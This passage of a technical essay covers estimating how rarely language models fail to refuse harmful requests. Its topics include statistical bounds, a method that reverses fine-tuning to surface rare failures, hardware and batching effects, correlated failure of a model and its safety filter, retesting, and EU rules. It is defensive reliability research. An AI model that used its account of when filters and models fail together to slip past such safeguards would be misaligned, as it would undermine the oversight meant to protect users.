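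The choice of test requests matters too. Zhao distinguishes tests that search for faults from tests that estimate how often users will meet them. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that strikes every five years would prevent ten in the same period. Most collections of harmful requests resemble tests that search for faults, because researchers choose the requests to expose weaknesses rather than to match what users send.

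Very low rates are expensive to measure directly. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, the bound was still about five failures per million for models that made no errors in an evaluation of size one million. (It is above three per million because it corresponds to a stricter confidence level than 95%.)

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, offer a cheaper method for failures that fine-tuning has made rare. For each possible next token u, they compare its probability before and after fine-tuning:

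d(u) = log p_before(u) − log p_after(u).

They then sample from a modified model in which

log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α d(u) − constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values reverse the fine-tuning further, until failures become common enough to count. The researchers use the failed answers to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

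The method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. With about 1,000 labelled answers, it could estimate failure rates near one in 100,000. These failures were mostly in code, such as comparing two secret values in a way that leaks timing information, so the method still needs to be tested on refusals. It also requires the full token probabilities of both models, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models.

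### From a rate to a number of incidents

Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of requests by the chance that each one fails. For refusals, the estimate also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. The example below applies this method to batching.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 million | Assumed |
| Share that are harmful | 0.1% | Assumed |
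| Chance that batching changes the decision | 0.16% | Measured by Kadadekar on three small models, after one person's manual review |

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0016 = 160 changed decisions a day.

The figure of 160 is not a forecast of extra harmful answers, because the measured rate includes changes from compliance to refusal and some of the test prompts were questions about social bias. The assumed share of harmful requests is the weakest input, and the result is proportional to it.

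At 100,000 harmful requests a day, Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary failure rate of 1.6% would mean 1,600 harmful answers a day. Silent hardware errors, at a rate of one in a billion requests, would affect a harmful request about once every 27 years.

The calculation also shows that a small test with no failures proves little at this scale. If a model receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with up to 300 harmful answers daily. Showing that the average is below one a day would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers sent.

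### What functional safety demands

Engineers who build automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants and similar equipment often follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor manufacturer, summarises the bands for each level in its guidance. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each per-demand band.

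| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often | Clean tests needed for the per-demand limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 30,000 |

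The per-demand SIL bands, which would place a failure rate of 0.16% in SIL 2, are misleading here because they apply to a system that has to act at most once a year. A chat service may have to refuse thousands of requests a day. If each processor handled 1,000 requests an hour and 0.1% were harmful, batching would change 0.0016 decisions per processor-hour, 160 times the upper hourly limit for SIL 1.

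A benchmark that treats every changed decision as a dangerous failure can't supply the rate of dangerous failures that IEC 61508 requires. Under that standard, engineers first identify the hazards and then decide which failures are dangerous. A harmful answer that repeats a well-known scam may hurt nobody, while one answer about a weapon could contribute to many deaths, yet the benchmark counts each as one failure.

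A low failure rate is not enough for safety-critical use. According to the engineering company ABB, a system must also meet architectural requirements, such as how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and engineers must design and build it using suitable methods.

Safety specialists disagree about whether failure rates are suitable for AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to borrowing methods designed for random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar correction can remove. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) classes fragile models and biased data as systematic too, though it notes that IEC 61508 isn't explicit about learned systems. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests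 instead that engineers give the AI part of the allowance they normally reserve for random failures.

Zhao's position is compatible with both views. A systematic fault can still have a failure probability, because nobody knows in advance exactly which inputs trigger it or how often users will send them.

The disturbances that affect refusals fall into different categories. A soft error is a random hardware failure. A quantized model that has lost some refusals has a systematic fault, which every copy shares. Sampling is randomness that developers add on purpose, and the 2020 proposal fits this case best. A developer who combined all three into one failure rate couldn't tell which failures a better design could prevent.

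Khlaaf also argues that a system can meet its developer's requirements and still cause harm, so even a model that never fails a refusal test may be unsafe. Safety engineers therefore look for hazards in a system's intended behaviour as well as in departures from it.

### Testing again after a change

A safety result applies to the weights, number format, batch setting and software that the developer tested. Zhao notes that a change to the software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate a reliability claim. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact setup that will serve users.

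Testing every combination of hardware and software settings would take a lot of work. A company with three number formats, two types of processor, four batch sizes and two software versions has 48 combinations. At 3,000 requests each, one round of tests would produce 144,000 answers for a judge to label, and the tests would have to be repeated whenever the serving software changes, which is often.

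Paired tests can reduce this work considerably. The developer sends the same requests to the old and new setups at temperature zero and labels only the answers whose text differs. Choosing requests near the refusal boundary reduces the work even more. If 0.16% of decisions change, a test needs about 1,900 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one change. But 22 of the 55 cases that Kadadekar reran changed again, and at that rate six requests would be enough.

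That is a best case, since all 55 had changed before. For a new model, developers could look for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers when sampled repeatedly, or for requests with a small refusal margin. They can also use a simple setup, since Kadadekar found that sending requests at the same moment and explicitly grouping them into a batch gave the same result more than 99% of the time.

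A test made up of borderline requests detects changes well, but it greatly overstates how often ordinary requests will fail. Estimating the failure rate in use from its result requires an estimate of how common borderline requests are. The test can also miss failures that don't depend on a small margin, which could come from fine-tuning or a fault like the one in Anthropic's token-selection software. Changes to the weights or to token selection therefore justify a full retest, including the most dangerous subjects and some harmless requests.

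Kadadekar also proposes prioritizing quantization first, then batch size, and then the mixture of requests in a batch, because quantization has much larger effects. This order seems sensible for a developer with a limited budget.

### Independent safeguards

If a service also has a filter, the chance that both safeguards fail is

P(model fails) × P(filter misses the answer, given that the model failed).

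If a model's safety tuning and its filter fail independently, the probability that the filter misses a harmful output when the tuning has failed equals the filter's usual miss rate. If the failures are not independent, that probability can be as high as 1, in which case the filter adds no protection.

Functional safety engineers allow for shared causes with a factor called β, the share of failures that disable all the redundant parts at once. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the full formula for two redundant channels. A simplified version, in which each channel fails with probability p, is

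P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp.

If a language model and its filter each fail 1% of the time (p = 1%) and their failures have no shared causes, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If 5% of each one's failures come from shared causes (β = 5%, an assumed value), both fail together about 0.06% of the time, mostly because of those shared causes. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of β for a language model and its filter.

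Several of these disturbances could make a model and its safety filter fail together. The two may run on the same defective processor, or a compiler fault may affect both. Heavy traffic can also change the batch size for both at once, which can change the model's output and the labels a text classifier gives.

Suppose one processor in 1,000 is defective, and a model and filter running on it each fail half the time. Averaged over the fleet, each has a failure rate of 0.05%. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate that both will fail on one request in four million. But if they always share a processor, both fail on one in 4,000.

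Running the filter on separate hardware and software would remove that connection, but it wouldn't help with a request that is borderline for both the filter and the model, especially if the filter is built on the same language model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes this problem for a caregiver robot whose safeguards partly share a language model. One of the three layers uses a separate model of the robot's physical movement, which makes it easier to estimate how often that layer would fail together with the others.

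### The European Union's rule on faults

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks, so resistance to jailbreaks alone wouldn't satisfy the article. The article sets no maximum failure rate, but it does require consistent performance throughout a system's life, which gives developers a reason to retest after changes.

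Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Machinery, which includes many robots, now falls under separate rules. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those for high-risk AI, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

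Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covered quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers therefore have no harmonised standard for showing that a system is resilient enough to faults.

An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but another rule in the 2026 regulation could apply to it. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies if the system exists for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training as a possible safeguard. A single failure caused by a passing hardware error would probably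 not count as reproducible, but regular failures to refuse by a quantized or fine-tuned model might.

### When refusing is not the safe action

Refusing is usually a safe way for a chatbot to fail, but a robot lifting a patient can't safely stop halfway, and a medical assistant that refuses a question about an overdose may delay treatment. Zhao defines failure as not providing the intended service, so a mistaken refusal counts as a failure.

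Which disturbances are dangerous depends on how a model is used. A bit flip that crashes a chatbot produces no harmful answer, but the same crash in a robot could interrupt control at a critical moment. The extra refusals that batching caused in Kadadekar's 15 models might make a chatbot slightly safer but a medical assistant slightly less safe.

Agents raise a different problem, because they can act many times and a harmful task may take several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) calculates what testers can conclude when an agent never succeeds at any step during testing. In one example, a dangerous task has four steps, and testers start an agent ten times at each step without a single success. They want to claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The results support that claim for at least 169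 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress after each failure.

The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher than in the test, whatever happened in earlier steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden condition that lasts for the whole task can break this assumption. Suppose the condition is present in 1% of tasks, and every step succeeds when it is present and fails otherwise. The agent then completes a two-step task 1% of the time, whereas multiplying the two steps' average success rates would give 0.01%. A defective processor or a badly quantized copy of the model could create such a condition, since either would affect every step.

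The margin argument also applies to these systems, but the failure rates from chat experiments don't, since a robot or medical system makes different choices and its mistakes have different consequences. Khlaaf recommends defining the conditions a system is designed to operate in, then identifying what could go wrong under them. For a system that runs on a language model, those conditions should include the processor, number format and serving load. If stopping is dangerous, the system also needs a fallback that works without the model, such as a separate controller that can lower a patient safely.
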